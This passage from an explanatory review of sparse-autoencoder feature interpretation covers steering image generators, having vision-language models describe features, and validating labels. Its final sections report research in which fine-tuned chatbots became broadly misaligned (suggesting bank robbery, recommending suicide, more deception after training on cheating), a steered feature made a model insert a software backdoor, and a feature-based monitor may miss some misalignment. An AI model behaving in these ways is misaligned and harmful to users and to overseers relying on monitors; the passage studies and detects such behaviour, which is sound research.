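Here μ_i is the feature's average activation when it fires, k is the number of SAE features that can fire at each position (ten), and γ is an adjustable strength, normally 1. Every position in the image gets the same update.

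Multiplying by k is meant to make up for the missing features, but it can overshoot. Suppose ten features normally fire with an activation of 2 each. The chosen feature is then set to their total, 20, which is ten times its usual strength. Decoder vectors have length 1, so if the ten are at right angles, the normal update has a length of √(10 × 2²), or about 6.3. The replacement has a length of 20, about three times as long.

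### Labels that held in the composition block

Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o label the features of the composition block. It saw ordinary generated images that activated a feature to different degrees, and some that did not activate it at all. The labels included "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs" and "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". The researchers then used CLIP to measure how well the labels matched several kinds of image:

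| Images compared with the label | Average CLIP similarity |
|---|---|
| Random images | 0.12 |
| Isolated images (empty-prompt intervention) | 0.19 |
| Ordinary images that strongly activate the feature | 0.21 |
| Images generated from the label itself | 0.25 |

The isolated images matched the labels almost as well as the ordinary examples did. GPT-4o wrote the labels without seeing any isolated images, so this is good evidence that labels based on the trigger also described the effect in a context quite unlike the original one.

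The averages are not conclusive. The scores for isolated images had a standard deviation of 0.04 across features, so some labels probably fitted much worse than others. Random images are also an easy comparison. A stricter test would score each isolated image against the labels of other features, to check that it matches its own label best.

The pictures sometimes helped correct a label. In an image of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, one feature fired on the suit, but its top examples and isolated image suggested that it had more to do with costumed characters at a festive event. Another fired on strings of lights but seemed to represent party decorations in general.

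The labels were worse at predicting when a feature would fire. For each label, the researchers found the 100 most similar prompts in a collection of 1.5 million and generated images from them. On average, the feature fired somewhere in 60% of these images, compared with 6% for random prompts, but it covered more than 30% of the picture in only 27% of them. Some of these apparent misses may be due to imprecise labels or to SDXL Turbo not drawing what the prompt described.

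### Textures and abstract pictures in other blocks

In the style block, isolated images looked like textures. Surkov and colleagues measured the images' CLIP similarity to the word "texture". It averaged 0.20, compared with 0.13 for random images and 0.18 for photographs of textures.

Whether a texture contradicts a feature's label depends on the label's wording. Images that strongly activate feature 4977 include a white tiger in the snow, a tiger next to a bottle and a mural of a tiger. "Tiger" would be a natural label, but the researchers call the feature "tiger texture" and have used it to edit a pirate's face and a cat. A picture of stripes with no animal would count against "tiger" but support "tiger texture".

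In the detail block, the isolated images were abstract and hard to relate to what else was known about the features. The researchers left them out of their figures and showed more examples from ordinary images instead. Yet most of the features were easy to interpret in ordinary images. Of the nine most active features in the sloth picture, six had the expected effect when the researchers weakened or strengthened them. The six included features for suit buttons, collars, the lower jaws of animals and the tops of tents. A feature for pavilions was among the three that did not behave as expected.

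An isolated image can therefore be a poor guide to a feature's usefulness in ordinary pictures. The researchers also tested this on a larger scale by transferring features between images generated from nearly identical prompts, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" in place of "pig". In eight of nine kinds of edit, SAE features brought the image closer to the desired prompt than neurons did, for the same amount of change to the picture. The detail block supplied the most features for adding, removing and changing objects, while the composition block, whose isolated images were the clearest, supplied few.

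The design of the test probably explains some of that last result. Each pair of prompts differed in one respect, so the two images would often have shared a composition. The researchers also chose features by how much their activations differed between the images, without first measuring each feature's effect.

### An empty prompt does not leave the network empty

Surkov and colleagues point out that features are still active when the prompt is empty. With the random noise they used, an empty prompt produces something like a painting of nature, mostly green and brown. The intervention replaces one block's update, but the other blocks keep processing the landscape. An image made this way therefore shows what a feature does when the network is generating a landscape without one block's usual contribution.

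A toy unit shows why this matters. Suppose a later part of the network computes

output = max(0, a + b − 1.5)

where a is a feature for an animal's jaw and b is a feature for an animal's head, supplied by another block. In normal use, both vary between 0 and 1.

| | No head (b = 0) | Head present (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Jaw feature off (a = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Jaw feature on (a = 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Jaw feature forced to 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

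Raising a from 0 to 1 does nothing without a head, but raises the output to 0.5 when there is one. Someone who tested the feature only on an empty prompt would conclude that it had no effect, even though "jaw" is a good label for it in pictures of animals. This fits the researchers' suggestion that features in the detail block often need relevant features from other blocks before they can influence the image. Testing vision-language models on white images could miss an effect for the same reason.

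Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, found a similar dependence in an older kind of image generator, a generative adversarial network trained on pictures of churches. In one layer of 512 neurons, they identified 20 that together make the network draw doors, and they forced these on at different places in the image. This added doors to buildings, with a size, angle and style that suited the wall, but added nothing in the sky or on trees.

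Bau and colleagues set each neuron to its average value at places where the network does draw a door, so the strength of the activation was not the problem. They also traced the change through the later layers and found that it had a larger effect near buildings than near trees or sky. Later layers therefore seem to suppress a door where it doesn't belong, although the researchers could not explain how.

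The tiger feature gives another example, in which the context is a second run of the same model. SDXL, the parent model of SDXL Turbo, normally runs once with the prompt and once without it at every step, then exaggerates the difference. If c is the output with the prompt, u is the output without it and w is the amount of exaggeration, the model uses

u + w(c − u)

Suppose adding a feature changes the output of a run by δ. If w is 5, adding the feature to both runs changes the result by only δ, because the difference between their outputs stays the same. Adding it only to the run with the prompt changes the result by 5δ. Adding it there and subtracting it from the other run changes the result by 9δ. Real networks are not this linear, but Surkov and colleagues saw the same pattern. When they added the tiger texture to both runs, it didn't appear even at double strength. Adding it only to the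 run with the prompt made it appear, and also subtracting it from the other run worked best.

### Steering too strongly

Someone who sees no effect on an empty prompt might turn the feature up. In the toy unit, forcing a to 3 with no head present gives an output of 1.5, three times the highest output in normal use. They could then wrongly conclude that the jaw feature can produce the effect alone.

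Strong steering can also produce the right answer in the wrong way. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example of a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its units computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The example has four natural inputs, and the unit is 0 on all of them:

| Input | x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ | Unit's output |
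|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| First class B input after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Steering from B to A means adding the difference between the average A input and the average B input, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The network now classifies the first B input as A, but only because of a unit that never fires on natural inputs. The experiment would seem to confirm that the steering direction represents A, but we would learn little from it about how the network normally recognises A.

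Grant and colleagues also show that this kind of side effect can stay hidden until the context changes. When they add a third class, C, and an extra context value to the network, the steered input is still classified as A if that value is below 0.75. Above 0.75 it is classified as C, which normally requires a value of at least 1. They recommend testing interventions in several contexts, and note that some experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15.

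The problem may be rare in practice, at least for some models. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested for it in language models by rerunning successful interventions with later neurons held within the ranges seen in normal use. If an answer depended on abnormal activity, it should change. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task, where Liu and Chen had deliberately kept the intervention away from the directions that normally carry the answer.

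The check can miss abnormal combinations of neuron activations when each activation is within its normal range. Liu and Chen planted such combinations in the models, and their methods did not detect them reliably. They also found that the distance between changed and natural activations was a poor guide. In one task, interventions that worked through a planted mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations than other successful interventions. The low rates are encouraging for moderate interventions on language models, but the study did not test an image feature applied everywhere at ten times its usual strength.

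### Adding features to ordinary pictures

"Feature icons", a technique from 2024, starts from a standard template image instead of an empty prompt. Its developers trained an SAE on numerical summaries of 1.4 million photographs. An image generator called Kandinsky 2.2 can turn such summaries back into pictures. The developers added each feature, at 7.5 times its maximum activation, to the template's summary and had the generator draw the result.

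A person judged that 88% of 200 randomly chosen icons clearly showed the change. Other features, including some for text and fine compression artefacts, left the template almost unchanged. These features may have little effect, or the template may lack something they need, as with the jaw and the head. The icons also made labelling easier. Gemini wrote labels from each feature's top examples and its icon, and a reviewer rated 63% of 200 sampled labels as good or great.

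The 88% is higher than one might expect from the results for SDXL Turbo's detail block, but the two methods differ in more than the starting picture. Kandinsky draws the whole image from the altered summary, so nothing else in the input conflicts with the change. In SDXL Turbo, the researchers altered only one block, and the rest of the network still received an empty prompt. Also, a clear icon shows only how a feature changes one template at an unusually high strength.

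In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested features in many ordinary pictures. Their benchmark has 1,000 cases, with 100 changes, such as making a dress red, in ten settings each. For each feature, they collected the 64 image patches that activated it most strongly, each from a different image. They used SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, to find the feature whose patches best matched the requested change. They then added this feature's decoder vector to the part of the image that showed the object, keeping the prompt and the starting noise the same.

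On average, the chosen features moved the object towards the description in all the SAEs and generators tested. With the best SAEs, a single feature achieved 78% to 86% of the improvement from a reference method, depending on the generator. The reference method used the model's activations for an image that already had the requested change. Choosing features worked better when the researchers subtracted the description "dress" from "red dress", because a search for "red dress" alone could pick a feature that responded to dresses and had little to do with red.

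This is encouraging for labels based on triggers, since the researchers selected features by what activated them and then found a related effect in other pictures. However, the scores are probably somewhat too high. The researchers used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to measure the improvement, so any quirks in its scoring could have raised the results at both steps. They also tried several strengths in every case and reported the one with the best score.

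Increasing a feature's strength did not always help. For one feature used to make a dress red, doubling the strength did not improve the dress but nearly doubled the change to the rest of the picture. Xu and colleagues suggest that this spillover depends on what the decoder vector writes into the model, which can't be seen from the patches that activate the feature.

### Comparing steering with optimised images

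Steering shows how a feature changes an image rather than what activates the feature, so a feature with a clear trigger could still produce an unclear steered image. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) compared steered images with dataset examples and with images optimised to activate the feature. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which starts from noise and removes it over many time-steps.

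Their method, latent visualisation by optimisation, applies activation maximisation to the compressed form of the image that the generator works on. A feature can be active for different reasons early and late in the process, so they chose up to three time-steps at which each feature was often among the most active, and made separate images for each. They did this for SAE features and, as a comparison, for individual neurons:

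| Unit | Highest activation reached | Normal range | Optimised images | Steered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature 9984 | 10.6 | Up to 3–4 | Strokes running from top left to bottom right | Uniform grey-beige strokes |
| SAE feature 10331 | 6.7 | – | A human figure at two of three time-steps | Mostly uniform grey-blue |
| Neuron 25 | 14.3 | 3–5 | A mixture of fur, eyes, noses and paws | Nothing recognisable |
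| Neuron 1214 | 11.7 | 2.5–3.5 | Butterfly shapes at one time-step, noise at two others | A vague focal point |

The dataset examples for feature 9984 show unrelated things. The optimised images had diagonal strokes at every time-step and from different starting points, which led the researchers to notice that the dataset examples were also arranged along a diagonal. They labelled the feature "diagonal composition". The steered images showed no sign of a diagonal arrangement.

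Two kinds of evidence make the label plausible, but both have weaknesses. The optimised images activated the feature at 7 to 10.6, two to three times its normal maximum, and images that maximise a feature can be a poor guide to how it responds in normal use. The neurons reached even higher activations without producing clear pictures, so a high activation alone doesn't make an image informative. The dataset examples are also limited as evidence, because many pictures contain some diagonal arrangement, and it is easier to see after looking at diagonal strokes. The researchers did not ask people who hadn't seen the optimised images to describe the examples.

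The comparison with steering is not clear-cut either. Each optimisation began from a steered image, and without one it collapsed into noise for every unit the researchers tried. At one time-step, the images for feature 10331 stayed plain and looked much like the steered images they started from. The results also depended on the regulariser. Feature 14 produced a muddy, crowd-like texture under weak settings and a clear picture of cables under stronger ones. The researchers preferred the cables partly because they matched the dataset examples.

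Poor steering results could also be due to the steering strength. Szokalski and Modrzejewski set the strength for SAE features to 500, which by their formula means 500 times the feature's largest activation in the dataset. Most features had no visible effect at much lower settings, and 1,000 gave high-contrast pictures. If features must be this strong to change an image made almost from scratch, the result may not show much about what they do at normal strength.

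The study covered one layer of one model. The researchers tuned the method on the first 30 SAE features and the first 30 neurons, and judged all the pictures by eye, so it is unclear how often optimisation would beat steering. They did not test whether adding feature 9984 at moderate strength to an ordinary picture makes its composition more diagonal.

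## Asking a model to describe a feature added to a white image

Most image models cannot generate images, so steering a feature in one produces no picture. A vision-language model can describe its input in words. It combines an image encoder, which turns an image into a grid of vectors, with a language model that takes those vectors and a written question as input. Ferrando and colleagues give such a model a white image, add one SAE feature at every position in the encoder, and use the model's description as the feature's label. These labels predicted what activates a feature less well than labels based on top-activating images, but they avoided one kind of mistake, and combining the two methods worked best.

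### How the method works

The idea comes from research on language models. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) took an activation from one prompt and inserted it into another prompt designed to make the model describe it. For instance, activations from the end of the name "Alexander the Great" produced descriptions of Great Britain at early layers, then of the Great Depression, and finally of Alexander at later layers.

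In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) did the same with SAE features. They asked Gemma 2B, a small Google model, what the word "X" means, and replaced the activation at "X" with a multiple of a feature's decoder vector. The model's definitions depended heavily on the size of the multiple. They were contradictory if it was too small and too generic to be useful if it was too large.

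Ferrando and colleagues used two vision-language models, Gemma 3 27B and InternVL3-14B. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on a middle layer of each model's image encoder, and another on a later layer of Gemma 3's encoder. They chose the steering strength using 500 features set aside for this. The chosen strength is probably a compromise, since Kharlapenko and colleagues found that the best strength varied between features. Ferrando and colleagues told the model that the image highlights some element, anything from a simple pattern to an abstract concept, and asked for a one-sentence description. Black images and random noise gave similar results to white images.

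### Scoring the labels

For comparison, the same language model wrote labels from the five images that activated each feature most. In one version, masks hid every part of the image where the feature was inactive. In the other, the model received the whole image with a green heatmap over the active parts. A third method gave the model the feature's top images while also steering with the feature.

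To test a label, the researchers used the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 to make pictures of what the label described, then measured how strongly those pictures activated the feature. The AUROC is the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random ImageNet photograph does, so a useless label should score about 0.5.

Two other scores use the five test photographs that activate the feature most. For the first, a segmentation model marks the area A that fits the label, and the researchers compare it with the area F where the feature fires:

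IoU = area in both A and F / area in A or F

The second score uses CLIP to measure how well the label matches the part of each photograph where the feature fires. These are the results for the middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder:

| Basis of the label | AUROC | Average activation on generated pictures | IoU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.211 | 0.186 |
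| Top images with masks | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.211 | 0.190 |
| Top images with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.198 | 0.187 |
| Both, with masks | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.216 | 0.193 |
| Both, with heatmaps | 0.838 | 0.505 | 0.203 | 0.189 |

An AUROC of 0.675 is modest, but the steered labels contain some information about the features. Ferrando and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 features, using either random vectors of the same length or the directions of other, randomly chosen features. The AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.439 with random vectors and 0.448 with other features' directions, and the average activation fell from 0.353 to 0.008. But the CLIP score fell only from 0.186 to 0.179 with random vectors. It barely distinguishes a real label from a meaningless one, so the small differences in the last column of the table are weak evidence of which method is best.

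The IoU and CLIP scores also favour labels based on examples. The test photographs are new, but they come from ImageNet and are again the ones that activate the feature most. The scores therefore don't penalise a label that fits only the strongest activations. Even so, labels from steering did as well on IoU as labels from masked examples.

All four scores also measure how well a label matches the feature's trigger, so a steered label that correctly described an effect different from the trigger would score badly. Steering did better at the later layer of Gemma 3's encoder, where its AUROC was 0.773, compared with 0.782 for masked examples and 0.857 for heatmaps. In InternVL3, steering scored 0.655 and the example-based labels scored about 0.77.

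### Naming the bird instead of the branch

When shown one feature's top images, the language model labeled the feature "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Steering with the feature on a white image made the model describe a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries. The feature seems to track the branches, and the bird appeared in the first label because birds often sit on branches in ImageNet photographs. Ferrando and colleagues call this contextual bias. Steering avoids it because a white image contains no bird.

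To count such cases, the researchers took the 300 features whose IoU scores differed most between the two methods. Gemma 3 27B sorted every label into "background", "animal" or "other", and they counted the features that had a background label from steering but an animal label from examples. With heatmaps, they found 125 in each model. The paper reports this as 47.7% for Gemma 3 and 41.7% for InternVL3, but 125 out of 300 is 41.7%, so the higher figure is probably a misprint.

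Neither percentage is a general error rate, because the researchers chose features whose labels disagreed. The true rate among all 7,690 working features in the Gemma 3 SAE is unknown, but it would be under 2% if no other feature had the problem. The count also assumes that the steered label is always right, so when steering wrongly labels a feature as background, the error is attributed to the label based on examples.

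Masks reduced the count to 23 features in Gemma 3 and 19 in InternVL3, presumably because they often hid the animal. Adding steering to the heatmaps helped much less, leaving 116 and 117. Yet in Gemma 3, labels based on heatmaps had a higher AUROC than labels based on masks. This may be because an image generator prompted for a bird on a branch also draws the branch, which activates the feature. A label that names the wrong part of the picture can therefore still get a high AUROC.

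Masks can cause a different error. Each layer of the encoder mixes information from across the image, so the place where a feature fires may not contain what made it fire. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced activations back to the parts of the image that caused them. They found a CLIP feature for roaring faces that needed eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth, so a mask that left only the mouth visible would hide part of what made the feature fire.

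The strongest examples can also be unrepresentative. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, note that a feature for weakly stained tissue might fire most strongly on empty microscope slides. They adapted Paulo and colleagues' detection score to images and tested labels on tissue slides. Labels based on the most extreme examples had an F1 of 64%, compared with 70% for labels based on a random sample from the top 60% of activations.

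### When the two labels agree

Ferrando and colleagues also used steering to check example-based labels. They measured how similar in meaning each feature's two labels were and kept only the features above a similarity threshold. As they raised the threshold, the AUROC and average activation of the remaining example-based labels improved in both models.

This makes sense if the two methods tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each method is right for 60% of features, their errors are independent, right labels always match, and two wrong labels match 5% of the time. Both labels are right for 36% of features, and both are wrong but match for 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.8%. So when the labels match, they are right about 98% of the time.

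The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same language model writes both labels. If wrong labels matched half the time, labels that agreed would be right only 82% of the time. Some of the measured improvement could also come from keeping features that are easy to label by any method.

Disagreement between the labels is weaker evidence that one is wrong. One label may correctly describe what triggers the feature while the other correctly describes its different effect, or both may express the same idea in different words. Kharlapenko and colleagues used Llama 70B, a larger language model, to compare their labels with example-based ones from Neuronpedia. They then checked 100 features whose labels Llama had marked as disagreeing. They judged both labels right for 35 or 39 of these features, depending on how strict they were.

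Under the stricter count, only the model's own label was right for 20 features, and only the example-based label was right for 21. Under the looser count, the numbers were 33 and 9. The counts differ because of cases like a feature that fires mainly on the word "compile", where the model gave the word's broader meaning but not the word itself. The Neuronpedia labels were also a weak comparison, because GPT-3.5 wrote them from only a few examples.

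### What the describing model adds

A model's description can include things that did not come from the feature. When Ferrando and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B the white image without adding any feature, it described a stylised bird in flight. The 4B and 12B versions correctly described a blank white space. The researchers suggest that the unnatural input may have confused the larger model, but the prompt's claim that the image highlights something could also have contributed.

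A feature with little effect might get a label about birds only because that is the model's default answer. The tests with random vectors show that default answers do not explain the average scores, but not which individual labels are defaults. Comparing each label with the model's description of the unsteered image would catch some of them. A smaller language model is not an obvious solution, because the steered labels improved with model size, from 4B to 12B and 27B.

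Ghandeharioun and colleagues similarly warned that in *Patchscopes*, the layers after the insertion can add information that the original activation did not contain. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this with invented people in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the people's biographies, then used a second copy, which had not seen the biographies, to answer questions about these people from the first copy's activations. The second copy got every answer wrong, both with *Patchscopes* and with a method that trains the describing model.

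They then reversed the roles, so that only the describing model had learned about the people. The activations could no longer contain the answers, but *Patchscopes* still answered 24% to 50% of questions correctly, depending on the topic, and the trained method answered 12% to 45%. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, because each topic had at most ten possible answers and *Patchscopes* got many attempts per question. Still, the results suggest that the describing model often used its own knowledge. Similarly, a model steered with a feature for feathery textures could describe a whole bird, even if the feature represents only the texture.

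Training may make descriptions more accurate. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that language models described their own features much better after a little fine-tuning than with the untrained placeholder method. Ferrando and colleagues propose trying such fine-tuning with vision-language models.

### Features that depend on the whole scene

A white image has no scene, and a feature may need other active features to have its usual effect. The jaw feature, for example, did nothing without a head. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) measured how much features in CLIP's image encoders depend on their surroundings. They cropped each image twice, shifting the second crop by one patch in each direction. The overlapping area had the same pixels in both crops but slightly different surroundings and a different position in the frame. A feature that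 responded only to local content should fire on the same part of the picture in both crops.

For each feature, they made a map of its activation over the overlapping area in each crop and scaled both maps to add up to 1. If M₁ and M₂ are the two maps and D is the length of the area's diagonal, then

score = EMD(M₁, M₂) / D

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the average distance that the activation in one map would have to move to produce the other. The researchers averaged the score over the five images that activated the feature most. In the smallest encoder, the overlapping area is 13 × 13 patches, so D is about 18.4. A feature whose activation moved by five patches would score 0.27, well above the cut-off of 0.14 for features that depend on the wider scene.

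Between 15% and 32% of features were above the cut-off in the three CLIP encoders. These features fired mostly on a few patches with unusually large activation vectors, which earlier research had linked to information about the whole image. When the researchers removed the local features from the smallest encoder's activations, a score for labelling each part of a picture fell from 25.9 to 11.7. When they removed the scene-dependent features instead, the score was 26.0. They found a similar split in three other families of image encoder, including SigLIP 2, a relative of the encoder in Gemma 3.

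A scene-dependent feature normally fires on a few patches of a full scene. Adding it to every position of a white image is very different, so the resulting description could be a poor guide to what the feature normally does. This is a prediction, because Ro and colleagues did not steer with the features. Their score also shows only that the location of the activation depends on the surroundings, and the activation could move around the image while staying just as strong overall. Top images may not provide a good label for these features either, since those of some features had little in common.

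Changing a feature in a real photograph preserves the scene. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) raised or lowered a feature where it was already active and turned the altered activations back into a picture. They asked GPT-5.6 which of two similar photographs activated the feature more. Adding the altered pictures to the feature's top and bottom images improved its accuracy in seven of eight tests, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Adding the bottom images alone had improved accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points.

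Steering moved the target feature in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases for features of individual patches. It did so in 87.0% of cases for features of a vector that summarises the whole image, but the researchers steered each of those by changing a combination of patch features that supported it. A whole-image feature may be easier to study together with the features it normally depends on.

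Meissen and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in a single feature, then had a language model label the feature from the pairs. Compared with using ordinary contrasting images, this raised the F1 from 65.9% to 67.2% for faces, where many features are local details such as glasses or hats, but lowered it from 69.6% to 65.2% for satellite images. Many satellite features describe a whole scene, such as "open water", and it is unclear what the same picture should show without the water.

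## Features that kept their meaning in photographs and after fine-tuning

Some feature labels have stayed accurate in settings very different from the ones they came from. An SAE trained only on text learned a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that also fires on photographs of the bridge. OpenAI labelled another feature partly from old web text, then used it to detect and control chatbots that had become malicious after fine-tuning.

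### The Golden Gate Bridge in photographs and other languages

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, which included no conversations in Claude's chat format. They then checked which features were most active on a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Some features fired strongly on images of all kinds, so they removed those that also fired on a picture of Taylor Swift. Of the rest, the bridge feature was the most active, followed by two features for San Francisco and one for landmarks.

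They also gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every language they show, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all 34 million features. The label would have failed this test if the feature had not fired on the Greek text, or if a general feature for bridges had a higher average activation.

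The features probably kept their meaning in photographs mostly because of the model itself. The SAE is applied to activations from the middle layer, where the model may already represent the bridge's name and a photograph of it in similar ways. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) found that classifiers built from SAE features also transferred between languages. But those classifiers combine many features, so they can work even if some of the features' labels don't fit in the other language.

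The Wikipedia test checks for misses, but only in a few sentences explicitly about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues said they had trouble measuring misses more widely because unbiased text about a concept is hard to generate.

They tested more thoroughly for false alarms by having another model rate how well the feature's activations fitted its label. The strongest activations all fitted well, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened.

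*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, objects that the bridge feature usually fires on things unrelated to the bridge, so its name gives a false sense of security. Both findings can be true if weak activations are much more common than strong ones. Templeton and colleagues argue that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and that rounding weak ones down to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. But a commenter on the post points out that later features may depend on the weak activations too. Someone who understands the bridge feature only when it fires strongly would then misunderstand those later features.

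### Errors in code

The bridge is a single object with a distinctive name. A feature for errors in computer code is a harder test, because errors can look completely different from one another. Templeton and colleagues tried out several possible labels for one such feature:

| Input | Does the feature fire? | Label this counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Python code with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt" | Yes | – |
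| Similar bugs in C and Scheme | Yes | "Python errors" |
| "Turn rihgt" in directions written in English | No | "Typos" |
| Dividing by zero | Yes | "Typos in code" |
| Telling a function to repeat a message −1 times | Yes | "Typos in code" |

On correct code, they then held the feature's activation at three times its maximum, and the model produced an error message. On the misspelled code, they held it at −5 times its maximum, and the model gave the answer that the code would have produced without the bug. When they also added a marker for a new line of code to the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the function correctly, although this depended on the details of the prompt.

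The feature's trigger and effect therefore agree in both directions. Another feature, which fires on functions that add numbers, passed a similar test. When the researchers raised it to five times its maximum, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2.

The researchers suspect that many other features represent other kinds of errors, so code may contain a bug even when the code-error feature stays off. This feature was also the only concrete example they had found of an abstract feature that worked across many programming languages. Features for Python syntax carried over to some extent to related languages such as Java, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell.

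### Cautions about safety-relevant features

Templeton and colleagues found features for unsafe code, scam emails, biological weapons and other dangerous subjects. Some passed small versions of the same tests. For example, one feature fires on discussions of software backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system, and on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery concealing a USB drive. When the researchers raised this feature's activation, the model wrote a backdoor into a program.

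The researchers cautioned that they had not shown any of these features to be useful for safety. Such features were unsurprising, because a model's training text is full of betrayal and killer robots. Steering can also produce behaviour that would not normally occur. The model produced racist text when a feature for hatred was held at 20 times its maximum activation, but the researchers compared this to forcing the model to do something it had been trained to resist.

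A correct label can also be misleading. When someone asks the model about itself, features for dangerous AI and for consciousness become active. This could simply be because the model is about to generate a statement that its developers trained it to be harmless.

The researchers said their methods could mislead them if the SAE divided up concepts messily, or if a feature's effects differed from what one would expect from the inputs that trigger it. In 2024, they had seen no evidence of either problem. Later research on other models found examples of both, including a feature for words starting with S that does not fire on "short" and a feature for "primary" that makes a model write "school".

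### How OpenAI found the "toxic persona" feature

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to behave badly on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. They called this emergent misalignment. For example, after OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

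Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for features behind this change in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o, then applied it to the chat model and to copies of the chat model that they had fine-tuned on bad advice. The features therefore had to remain useful after both chat training and fine-tuning.

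For each feature, they calculated

Δ = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

The averages came from 44 prompts likely to reveal misalignment. The researchers ranked the features by their average Δ across nine misaligned models. Eight of these had learned to give obviously wrong advice in different fields, such as health and law, and one had learned to write insecure code. The researchers then narrowed down the features in four steps:

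1. They kept the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each feature at the same strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
3. They tried 15 strengths for each of these and chose the highest that left at most 10% of the answers incoherent.
4. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the most effective feature was tenth in the original ranking. To label it, the researchers looked at web text that activated it strongly and found quotes from morally questionable characters, including a wartime transcript of two German airmen joking about their attacks. They called the feature "toxic persona".

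In the chat model, the same feature fired most strongly on passages that users had described as offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Someone who saw only these conversations might have labelled it "jailbreaks". The BERT neurons similarly seemed to have different meanings in different datasets.

But a connection was plausible, because many jailbreaks tell the model to play a character without morals. Wang and colleagues tested this on 15,000 prompts from a jailbreak collection and 15,000 ordinary instructions. The feature's peak activation distinguished jailbreaks that describe such a character from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The second result supports the label "persona", because a feature that fired equally on all jailbreaks would not have separated the two kinds.

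### Steering and detecting misaligned models

Raising the feature in the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a cartoon villain, such as a wish for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Some of the answers were incoherent or ended abruptly. Lowering the feature in misaligned models made them behave better. According to OpenAI, this removed almost all the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, but worked less well on the model trained on bad legal advice.

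The effect fits "toxic persona" better than a broader label such as "misalignment". Raising the feature led the model to recommend illegal acts more often, but not to make more factual errors. A feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors.

The change in the feature's activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the subjects on which Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned them. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they had chosen the feature partly for its increase in nine misaligned models. Models trained in other ways provide a better test:

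| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Toxic persona feature |
|---|---|---|
| Data with 5% insecure code or wrong health advice | None | Rises substantially |
| Examples of cheating on coding tasks | None on the main test, but more deception on others | Rises, but less than in broadly misaligned models |
| Human-written data, starting from normal GPT-4o | Some, mostly when answers are also incoherent | Not very active |
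| Human-written data, starting from GPT-4o without safety training | Up to three times as many as before, with coherent answers | Not very active |

The first row could be an early warning or a false alarm. The models showed no misalignment with 5% bad data, but became misaligned once the share reached 25% for health advice or 75% for code. A developer checking training data would probably want the alert, but someone asking whether the current model was dangerous might not.

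The toxic persona feature may have missed misalignment in the last two rows. Wang and colleagues think the third row shows a different phenomenon, in which a model writes garbled, provocative text that is occasionally malicious. That explanation fits the last row less well. Before fine-tuning, about half of that model's misaligned answers recommended suicide to people who had asked for help with a personal problem, and fine-tuning mostly produced more answers of the same types. A monitor based on the feature might not detect this increase. The feature's label could still be correct, since a model can give dangerous advice without adopting a toxic persona.

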